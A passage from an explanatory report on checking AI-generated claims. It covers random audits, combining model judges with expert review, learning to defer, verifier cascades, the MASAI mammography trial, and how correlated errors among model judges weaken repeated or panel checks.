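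American courts have used random audits to check document searches. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered one for parties that used software to exclude documents before any person read them. The audit takes 500 documents from those the search identified as relevant, 500 from those a human reviewer rejected and 2,000 from those the software excluded. An expert reviews all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. Mixing the groups also keeps relevant documents from being so rare that the expert overlooks them.

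The table applies the order's method to invented results:

| Source | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 20,000 | 10 of 500 | 400 |
| Excluded by software | 170,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 1,700 |

The search found an estimated 9,000 of 11,100 relevant documents, or 81%, so its false rejection rate was about 19%. Only 1% of the documents excluded by the software were relevant, but it excluded so many that they account for most of the relevant documents that were missed. Given the sampling error for the excluded documents alone, the true share found could be from about 75% to 86%. Under the order, finding 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but it also matters whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the parties already had.

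A random audit of accepted claims has to include those the judge was confident about, because experts who review only the doubtful ones will miss errors among the confident verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* recommends dividing the outputs into groups by confidence, sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by group size. This gives a sound estimate even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only determine the groups. In a test on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, estimates of its accuracy from 200 human labels had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the labels matched its size. The error was 4.6 points when every group received the same number of labels, because many of the labels then went to small groups. That was worse than an ordinary random sample, which would have had an error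 of about 2.8 points.

### Letting a model rate everything and experts rate a sample

A model judge can reduce the number of expert reviews an audit needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the model rates every item and experts rate a random subsample. The user predicts the expert rating of every item from the model's rating, averages the predictions, and corrects that average by the mean difference between expert and predicted ratings in the subsample.

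Suppose a cascade has accepted 2,000 claims without expert review, and a second model judge marks 90% of them as correct. Experts then review a random sample of 100, of which the judge had marked 90 as correct. They find that six of those 90 are wrong and three of the other 10 are correct. The judge therefore overcounted correct claims by three in 100, so the estimate for the whole batch is 90% − 3% = 87%. The standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 from the expert reviews alone.

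This estimate doesn't depend on the judge being right. If the judge were much too generous, the expert reviews would show it and the correction would be larger. But the claims the experts review have to be chosen at random, with known probabilities, or the correction will not apply to the other 1,900 claims.

Kim also gives a formula for the number of reviews. If experts working alone would need *m* reviews to reach the desired precision, and the model rates *N* items, the number of expert reviews falls to

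*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*m* − *R*²)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in expert ratings that the model's ratings predict. With *m* = 200, *R*² = 0.7 and *N* = 2,000, the experts need to do only 65 reviews. Adding model ratings could save at most five more, because the number of expert reviews never falls below *m*(1 − *R*²), which is 60.

An *R*² of 0.7 is optimistic for many verification questions. In the example with 2,000 claims, the judge agreed with the experts on 91 of 100, but its *R*² is only about 0.32, because two raters who accept most claims often agree by chance. Even with unlimited model ratings, such a judge can save only about a third of the expert reviews. Kim also warns that a small pilot study may overestimate *R*², which would leave the audit with too few reviews.

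Experts should review more of the claims on which the judge is less reliable. Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is modest. A bad split takes many more, since 150 reviews from the first group and 45 from the second give the same precision with 195 in total.

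Another way to use a judge is to have experts measure its two error rates, then use those rates to correct the share of claims it accepts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tested this method with eight models judging one another's answers and found that it could save human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it this way would take four times as many human labels as a plain random audit. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so a small difference magnifies sampling error. Kim's design avoids this problem if the user fits the predictions to expert ratings, because a worthless judge then does no harm, although it saves no reviews.

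The audit can also adapt as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that lets a user check the estimate repeatedly and stop once it is precise enough. In tests, the method's guarantee held even when all the model judges failed on the same cases, about 8% of the total, because the guarantee relies on the randomised human reviews. For the narrower task of measuring how well a judge agrees with people, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues report in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that choosing items for human review systematically can improve precision by up to 41% over random sampling.

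All these estimates treat the expert's verdict as correct. If experts miss a third of the wrong claims in a random sample, the audit will underestimate the error rate by a third, and a larger sample won't fix that.

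## Whether case-by-case routing beats a fixed arrangement

A cascade chooses a verifier separately for each claim, while a fixed arrangement uses the same verifier or set of verifiers for every claim. A fixed arrangement is simpler because it needs no confidence scores or thresholds, so case-by-case routing is worthwhile only if it makes fewer mistakes at the same cost or costs less for the same number of mistakes.

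Case-by-case routing can beat a fixed arrangement only if the verifiers fail on different claims, so that switching helps more on some claims than on others. Something known before the costly check must also predict which claims benefit most from switching.

### An example with two judges

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 claims about numbers and 1,000 about citations, and two model judges charge the same price. Judge A is right on 95% of the number claims and 70% of the citation claims, and Judge B's rates are the reverse.

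| Arrangement | Right on numbers | Right on citations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A checks everything | 950 | 700 | 82.5% |
| Judge B checks everything | 700 | 950 | 82.5% |
| Numbers to A, citations to B | 950 | 950 | 95% |
| The same, but the sorter misplaces one claim in five | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| Half of the claims to each judge at random | 825 | 825 | 82.5% |

In the last row, the router can't tell the two kinds apart, and the whole gain disappears even though the judges differ as much as before.

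A hypothetical router that already knew the right answers, which researchers call an oracle, could do better than any of these. If the judges err independently within each kind of claim, at least one of them is right on 98.5% of the claims, so the oracle would score 98.5%. That score doesn't depend on whether a real router has any information for telling which judge is right, so a high oracle score doesn't show that anyone can build a good router.

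The gain also disappears if the judges have the same weaknesses. If B were right on 97% of the numbers and 72% of the citations, it would beat A by two points on each. Sorting the claims would then be pointless, because those two points would be worth B's price for both kinds of claim or for neither.

### Modelling the expert's errors

Sending every claim the first verifier is uncertain about to a second one can backfire if the second specializes in another field, as when an algebraist receives claims about statistics. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes learning to defer, a method that accounts for both verifiers' errors. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma is often wrong about the non-pigmented form. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the model should handle them despite its low confidence.

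Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty in Chow's approach with the expert's actual loss on the case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it is for an expert who never makes mistakes.

Suppose the algebraist has time to review only one of two claims, and the judge decides the other. On the statistics claim, the judge has a 60% chance of being right and the algebraist 55%. On the algebra claim, the judge has an 80% chance and the algebraist 98%. Escalating the statistics claim, where the judge is less reliable, gives 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35 right verdicts on average. Escalating the algebra claim gives 0.60 + 0.98 = 1.58.

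Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this idea into a simple training method. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and minimise the following loss on each training example:

−log *p*(correct answer) − *m* log *p*(defer)

Here *m* is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore pushes the model towards deferring only on the kinds of cases the expert handles well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

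Training the model and the router together can also improve the model. In one published example, the data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A model trained on all the data has to fit both groups and will probably fit neither. If the model is trained jointly with the router, the router can send the larger group to the expert and the model can learn the smaller one well.

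Users of a commercial model judge usually can't retrain it, but they can train a separate router on the judge's errors and the expert's. Training the router requires expert verdicts on claims with known answers, including claims the judge was confident about. A cascade doesn't normally collect verdicts on those confident claims, because the expert sees only what the judge escalates. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decision data and simulated their decision-makers instead. The experts may also change, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses.

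### Two models and a human

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tests a three-tier cascade on multiple-choice questions. A small model, Llama-1B, answers first. A larger one, Llama-8B, then estimates the probability that the answer is right, which takes much less computation than writing its own answer. If the probability is too low, the larger model answers the question. If the estimate is too uncertain at either stage, the question goes to a human. The researchers used 100 labelled examples to calibrate the estimates.

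The first test left out the human and measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra computation. The benchmark was the same measure for replacing the small model with the large one on every question. Choosing between the two models at random gains accuracy at the benchmark rate, so a higher rate means that the probability estimates contain useful information. The cascade's rate was 118% higher than the benchmark on easy school science questions and 38% higher on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions, it was 6% higher on one and 4% lower on the other, both well within the margin of error. When the small model checked its own answers, there was no clear gain on any of the four sets.

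A second test added the human tier. A wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, a referral to the human carried a penalty of 0.1, and computation added a small amount. The system adjusted its thresholds whenever the human supplied an answer. Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total penalty than either model alone with the option of asking the human on three of the four question sets, and showed no clear difference on the fourth, the medical set MedQA. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, the version at the NeurIPS conference later that year, adds a fifth set and reports that the cascade beat single models in most cases.

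The "human" in this test was the answer key, so it never erred. Learning to defer has no advantage over escalating doubtful cases when the expert is always right. The workshop paper also does not compare against an important fixed arrangement, which is to send every question straight to the human. The penalty would have been 0.1 per question, lower than for any model that answers everything and is wrong more than 10% of the time. On the medical questions, where the probability estimates were little help, that arrangement might have been hard to beat.

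A single model at each tier may also escalate questions too readily. In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues have several AI agents discuss an ambiguous question before the system passes it to the next tier.

### One or two readers for a mammogram

The strongest evidence for routing comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

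*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final outcomes, including interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

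| Outcome | With AI | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arm needed 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with an upper confidence limit of 18%.

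The trial is excellent evidence for AI support and routing combined, but it doesn't isolate the effect of routing. Cutting the number of readings is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, so the AI's marks and scores probably helped the radiologists. The trial had no group in which one radiologist with AI support read every mammogram. That fixed arrangement would have taken about 53,000 readings, not far below the 61,248 in the AI arm, so most of the saving came from dropping the second reader for most women. Compared with that arrangement, routing added a second reader for the high-score group, and we don't know how many cancers that reader found.

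*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different fixed arrangement, tested in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI read every mammogram independently alongside two radiologists. Together they also found more cancers than conventional reading did, but none of these trials compared this arrangement directly with MASAI's routing.

The software's score also predicts some cancers better than others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers detected at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the cancers that readers had missed would have gone to a single reader. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval ones, so an update can change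 what a score of 10 means without giving that score to more of the cancers for which a second reading matters most.

### From mammograms to AI outputs

Mammography is an unusually good setting for routing because every case raises the same question, the population changes slowly, and missed cancers usually become known within a few years. AI-written research reports are a harder setting because they contain many kinds of claims, the model that writes them may change every few months, and a wrong lemma may never be discovered.

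Among the claims in such reports, citations are probably the most like mammograms, because a checker applies the same test to thousands of them and can establish the answer for a sample. Claims that a theorem is important are much less similar. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, found a similar divide within medicine. AI support improved doctors' detection of cancers and polyps in randomised trials. But in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

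MASAI's method applies to AI outputs better than its numbers do. The trial compared whole procedures by random assignment, then waited to see what each had missed. A similar trial would randomly assign AI-written reports to routed or fixed checking and count the errors people later found in claims that passed.

### 480 routers and no gain

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTEAUDIT*, made the comparison with fixed arrangements that most routing studies leave out. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems, each with one answer from a small model and one from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The small model was right on 45% or 65% of the problems, depending on its size, and the larger one on 89%. Three checks were available:

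- The small model assesses its own answer.
- A program tests whether the two answers agree, and the larger model judges them.
- The larger model assesses its own answer.

A small neural network then chose one of the two answers using the results of the checks that had been run. The researchers tested four settings, combining each of two sizes of small model with either the first two checks or all three.

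Running only the agreement check was as accurate as running every check, at about 90% in all four settings. Always running that one check would have saved as much as a router that ran half of the checks with no loss of accuracy, even though the router would have looked successful compared with running every check.

The team trained 480 routers with six methods and several kinds of input. In the study's main setting, the penalty for running every check equaled a loss of 10 percentage points of accuracy. No router beat the best fixed choice in that setting. Routers trained with the most successful method either learned to run the same check every time or did slightly worse than that.

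An oracle that always ran at least one check would have gained the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy. When it could also decline to answer, the upper bounds on its gain were 3.4 to 4.5 points. The possible gains were small because the checks tended to fail on the same problems. The errors of the small model's self-check correlated with those of each other check at 0.57 to 0.88. All the checks examined the same answers, and two used the same larger model.

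At other prices, the potential gain from routing was often greater, but the routers still couldn't achieve it. In 45 of 64 combinations of setting and price, the oracle beat the best fixed choice by at least one point, while no tested router appeared to beat it by more than one point. The researchers hadn't verified the reliability of these bounds. If the bounds are right, the routers lacked either a signal that predicts which check to run or the ability to use one.

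These results don't show that routing is useless. The models were small, the problems were grade-school level, and none of the checks worked in a fundamentally different way, such as by running a program. The study also had little power to detect small gains. In simulations, its test detected a true one-point gain only about 3% of the time and a three-point gain 44% of the time.

### Judges with the same confident errors

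*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a similar result with larger models and more varied tasks. It compared two judges that return only probabilities, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with language models that reason before giving a verdict and cost 16 to 357 times as much. The judges applied written criteria to essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts, for a total of 5,003 verdicts in nine datasets with human labels.

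A cascade from a cheap judge to a language model can be more accurate than the language model alone only on claims that the cheap judge keeps and gets right but the language model would have got wrong. There were few of these for JEV, although a cascade seems promising because the two work so differently and the cheap judges' confidence was informative on most of the datasets. On the seven datasets with graded scales, the language models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96% of its most confident errors, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

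Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. But the language models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

In the main test, the researchers chose the threshold on separate data. Cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and were less accurate than that judge on six of the nine datasets. Choosing the threshold with hindsight and trying other ways of running the same low-priced language models raised the largest gain to 2.7 points. The overall result was the same with more expensive models as the second tier.

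On seven of the nine datasets, a cascade starting with JEV matched the best language model for less than half its cost. This result agrees with Li and colleagues' live test of a cascade from JEV to GPT-6.

A cascade can be more accurate than its second tier alone and still be less accurate than a fixed arrangement. On a set of learner essays, a cascade from the Decider to a language model was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model alone, but 3.7 points less accurate than asking the Decider about every essay in a different question format, which would have been far cheaper.

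### The right baseline for a claim of savings

A claim that routing saves money should therefore include a comparison with the best single verifier or fixed set of verifiers at the same cost. Suppose a cheap judge costs $1 per question and is right 82% of the time, and an expensive one costs $10 and is right 90% of the time. A router that chooses between them costs $4 on average, 60% less than the expensive judge, and is right 85% of the time. Sending a random third of the questions to the expensive judge and the rest to the cheap one also costs $4 on average and is right 84.7% of the time, so the router's choices add only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

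The fixed options compared with a router should include sending everything to a person and, if the user can do without an answer, checking nothing. When Hu and colleagues left out the second option in an earlier analysis, 12 of 28 comparisons seemed to leave room for a better router. In all 12, the checks cost more than a right answer was worth, so the best policy was to run none. Every option also has to use the same claims and the same rule for combining verdicts, or a difference in the rule may look like an effect of routing.

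Before building a router, a user can calculate how much an oracle, which chooses verifiers with perfect hindsight, would gain on a labelled sample where every verifier has judged every claim. If the oracle would add only a point or so, no router can add more on that sample. Hu and colleagues recommend this check because they trained their 480 routers before learning how little there was to gain.

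## How errors combine across tiers

A router gains little by choosing between two verifiers that tend to fail on the same claims. Shared failures do more harm when both verifiers must accept a claim, because the second misses much of what the first missed. When a single verifier decides each claim, shared failures don't affect the average error rate, so that arrangement is easier to analyse.

### When one tier settles each claim

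Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 claims, and each claim gets its final verdict from one of three tiers.

| Tier | Claims settled | Error rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Model judge | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Experts | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.6% | 46 |

The overall error rate is an average of the tiers' rates, weighted by the share of claims each tier settles:

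overall error rate = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + *s*₃*e*₃

Here *s* is a tier's share of the claims and *e* is its error rate on them. The formal checker's 2% error rate comes from formal statements that don't match the original claim. The experts have the highest error rate because they receive the hardest claims. If the judge had settled the experts' 200 claims, it might have got 60 wrong instead of 20.

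The experts settle a fifth of the claims but make 43% of the errors. Halving their error rate would remove 10 errors, while halving the formal checker's would remove 3.

The overall false acceptance rate is also a weighted average of the tiers' rates, but each tier is weighted by its share of the wrong claims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and 10 of them go to the formal checker, 30 to the judge and 60 to the experts. If the tiers accept 10%, 20% and 30% of these, the cascade accepts 1 + 6 + 18 = 25 wrong claims. If it also rejects 21 correct claims, it makes 46 errors in total. A cascade with an error rate of 4.6% can therefore accept a quarter of the wrong claims it receives.

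People often need a whole report to be right, which is much harder to achieve than a low average error rate. If a report contains 20 claims that are each 98% reliable, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each claim to be 99.7% reliable. With the mix of tiers in the table (six claims settled formally, ten by the judge and four by experts), the chance is only 39%.

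Errors may also cluster, as when one misread definition spoils four claims in the same report. Suppose 50 reports contain 20 claims each and 98% of the claims are correct, so 20 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The number of error-free reports is 49 if all 20 errors are in one report, about 33 if errors are independent, and 30 in the worst case, where each error is in a different report. The error rate per claim is the same in all three cases, so a user who needs whole reports to be right should also count the error-free reports.

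### When every tier must accept

The Viola–Jones face detector, published in 2001, is a standard example of a cascade in which every stage must accept. It examines small windows of a photograph, at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each contains a face. Very few do; a test set of 130 photographs with 507 faces produced about 75 million windows.

The first stage checks two patterns of light and dark, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks. It discards more than half of the windows without a face and keeps nearly all the faces. Each later stage checks more patterns but runs only on the windows that every earlier stage accepted. The full detector has 32 stages and over 4,000 patterns, but it checks an average of only eight per window.

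Suppose a detector has ten stages, and each accepts 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach it. The rates multiply:

- share of faces accepted = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- share of other windows accepted = 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 6 in a million

Ten weak tests can thus combine into a very strict one, but the base rate still matters. With a false alarm rate of six in a million, 75 million windows would produce about 440 false alarms, almost as many as the roughly 460 faces the detector would find.

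The rates can be multiplied even if the stages' errors are correlated, because each rate describes only the windows that reach that stage. Windows that reach the tenth stage have passed nine tests, so they look much more like faces than a random patch of wall does, and rejecting 70% of them is much harder. The developers therefore trained each new stage on the false positives of the earlier ones.

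Multiplying rates from a shared test set does assume independence. Suppose a team tests two model judges on the same 500 wrong claims and finds that each accepts 10%. Multiplying gives 1%, or five claims that both accept. The true number depends on the correlation *ρ* between their verdicts on wrong claims:

share of wrong claims both accept = *a*₁*a*₂ + *ρ*√(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂(1 − *a*₂))

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two false acceptance rates. With a correlation of 0.56, 6% of the wrong claims, or 30, pass both judges. The second judge accepts 30 of the 50 wrong claims that the first accepted, so its false acceptance rate on the claims that reach it is 60%, not 10%.

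The safest approach is to test the second judge on the first one's false acceptances, as the face detector's developers did. This needs many claims that are known to be wrong. If the first judge accepts 10% of them, collecting 100 false acceptances takes about 1,000 such claims.

False rejections add up too. Few verifiers of AI output accept 99% of correct claims. If each of three tiers rejects 20% of the correct claims that reach it, only 51% pass all three. Shared weaknesses reduce this loss, because tiers that would reject the same correct claims reject fewer in total.

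### Repeating a check

A common way to make a model judge stricter is to run it several times and accept an answer only if every run accepts it. Hidayet Aksu's *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect when errors are independent. The odds that an answer is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Each acceptance multiplies those odds by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones.

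If half of the answers are correct, the odds that a given answer is correct start at 1 to 1. When a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones accepts the answer, those odds are multiplied by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. One acceptance makes the answer 76.9% likely to be correct, and five acceptances make it 99.8% likely if the verifiers' errors are independent.

In practice, some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what follows from this. Each wrong answer has its own acceptance rate *α*, the chance that one run of the verifier accepts it. An obvious blunder has an *α* near 0, and a subtle error may have one near 1. An answer with acceptance rate *α* passes *k* runs with probability *αᵏ*. Averaging over all wrong answers gives

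chance that a wrong answer passes *k* checks = E[*αᵏ*]

where E stands for the average. This average is called the *k*-th moment of the acceptance rate. Unless all wrong answers have the same *α*, it is larger than the *k*-th power of the average acceptance rate whenever there are at least two checks.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 wrong answers are easy to catch, with an *α* of 10%, and half are hard, with an *α* of 50%. The average *α* is then 30%.

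| Checks passed | Easy ones left | Hard ones left | Total left | Total if every *α* were 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 250 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 5 | 125 | 130 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 63 | 27 |
| 5 | 0 | 15.6 | 16 | 2.4 |

The first check removes 70% of the wrong answers, as expected. Five-sixths of those left are hard, so the second check removes only 57%. By the third check, nearly all the wrong answers left are hard, and each further check removes only about half of them.

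If *p* is the share of answers that are correct at the start and the verifier never rejects a correct one, the share of correct answers among those that pass *k* checks is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)E[*αᵏ*])

Han's main example again starts with half of the answers correct and an average *α* of 30%. The acceptance rates follow a beta distribution, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

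| Checks passed | Correct, if errors are independent | Correct, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, a user who assumes independence would expect about one wrong answer in 400 but get one in 21. If errors are independent, doubling the number of checks squares the share of wrong answers that get through. In the correlated example, doubling eventually cuts that share only to about a third of its previous value.

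Han tested this mathematical model only on synthetic data, using 4,000 simulated cases at a time. The tests show that the method can recover a correlation built into the data, but not that real verifiers follow the same curve. The model also gives each answer a single acceptance rate that applies to every check. That suits repeated runs of one judge, or a group of very similar models, but not a cascade from a judge to Lean to an expert.

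Running a real judge twice on each of a set of wrong answers is enough to estimate the correlation between its errors. If the judge accepts 30% of the answers on each run and 15.3% on both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The wrong answers should come from the model whose work the judge will check, because a judge that catches other errors well may still miss the kind this model makes.

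### Blind spots and harmful checks

Some wrong answers may pass every time. If a share *s* of the wrong answers falls in such a blind spot, E[*αᵏ*] can never drop below *s*, and the share of correct answers among those accepted can never rise above

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If half of the answers are correct and 10% of the wrong ones are in the blind spot, the ceiling is 91%. If only 2% of the answers are correct, as with the AI agent's attempts at Erdős problems, the ceiling falls to 17% with the same blind spot. Running the same judge more times wouldn't raise either ceiling.

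The ceiling is hard to measure. In Han's simulations, five runs per answer could barely distinguish wrong answers that always pass from ones that pass 97% of the time, and separating them clearly took 50 runs. Han cites Ken Tsui's tests of 14 open models as evidence that blind spots are large. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when they came from outside. A second check might catch some of the missed errors, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure the size of a permanent blind spot.

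The formula for the ceiling assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If it rejects some correct answers, extra checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose there are 1,000 correct answers, each with a 70% chance of passing a check, and 1,000 wrong ones, of which 100 always pass and 900 each have a 20% chance of passing.

| Checks passed | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Share correct |
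|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 280 | 71% |
| 2 | 490 | 136 | 78% |
| 3 | 343 | 107 | 76% |
| 5 | 168 | 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 28 | 100 | 22% |

Each check removes 30% of the correct answers. The first two checks help because they remove a larger share of the wrong ones, 72% and then 51%. After that, the judge never catches most of the remaining wrong answers, so the third check removes only 21% of them.

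Another check helps only if, among the answers that have passed so far, it accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. After many checks, the only answers left are those the judge accepts almost every time. Han proves that extra checks eventually do harm if correct answers become scarce faster than wrong ones as the acceptance rate approaches 100%. In Han's example, the judge accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of correct answers among those accepted rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20, where the independence formula predicts nearly 100%.

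Han suggests that generating new answers until one passes avoids this problem, because rejecting a correct answer then only causes a delay. But if the new answers have the same mix of acceptance rates as the old ones, an answer that passes ten checks in the table above still has only a 22% chance of being correct.

The harm from repeated checks depends on how false rejections are distributed. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that AI models wrote to check the work of agents. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, correct or not. When false rejections are this concentrated, a second run loses few additional correct answers, because the bad programs have already rejected everything and the others rarely reject correct work. Testing the programs on a single correct example per task would expose the bad ones so that they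 could be replaced.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. On another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

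This matters when a model grades other models against its own answers, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. In the same study, such judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

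effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.39 reduce random variation as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges would. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. The number doesn't measure accuracy, so two independent judges may be more or less accurate than the panel.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

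Human annotators often disagree on such questions, so some of these errors are differences of opinion. But the panel had only about 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so differences of opinion can't be the whole explanation. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families.

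Newer, more accurate models seem to share more of their errors than older ones do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For five older open-weight models on the same pairs, the correlation was 0.20.

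Mistakes in the answer key may account for part of the difference. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, and the judges otherwise erred independently on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.33. These mistakes would hardly affect the correlation for the open-weight models, because those models are wrong on about a third of the pairs.

The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so a weak judge can sometimes be a more useful second check than a strong one. The table applies these correlations to 500 wrong claims, of which the first judge accepts 10%. (The study compared pairs of responses, so its correlations may not carry over to single claims.)

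| Second judge | Wrong claims it accepts on its own | Correlation with the first | Wrong claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, independent | 10% | 0 | 5 |
| Strong, similar to the first | 10% | 0.56 | 30 |
| Weak, different from the first | 35% | 0.07 | 23 |

The weak judge leaves fewer wrong claims undetected than the similar strong judge, but it may also reject a third of the correct claims. In a majority vote, both its false acceptances and its false rejections count against it. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open-weight ones, the panel had more effective votes than the three frontier models from different companies (3.8 compared with 1.4) but was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

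Correlations between pairs of verifiers don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges each check the same 400 wrong claims. In the first case, 100 claims fool all three judges, and a different 100 fool each judge alone. In the second case, a different 100 claims fool each pair of judges but not the third, and the last 100 fool nobody. In both cases, each judge accepts 200 claims, and any two judges share exactly 100, as they would if they were independent. But all three accept 100 wrong claims in the first case and none in the second.

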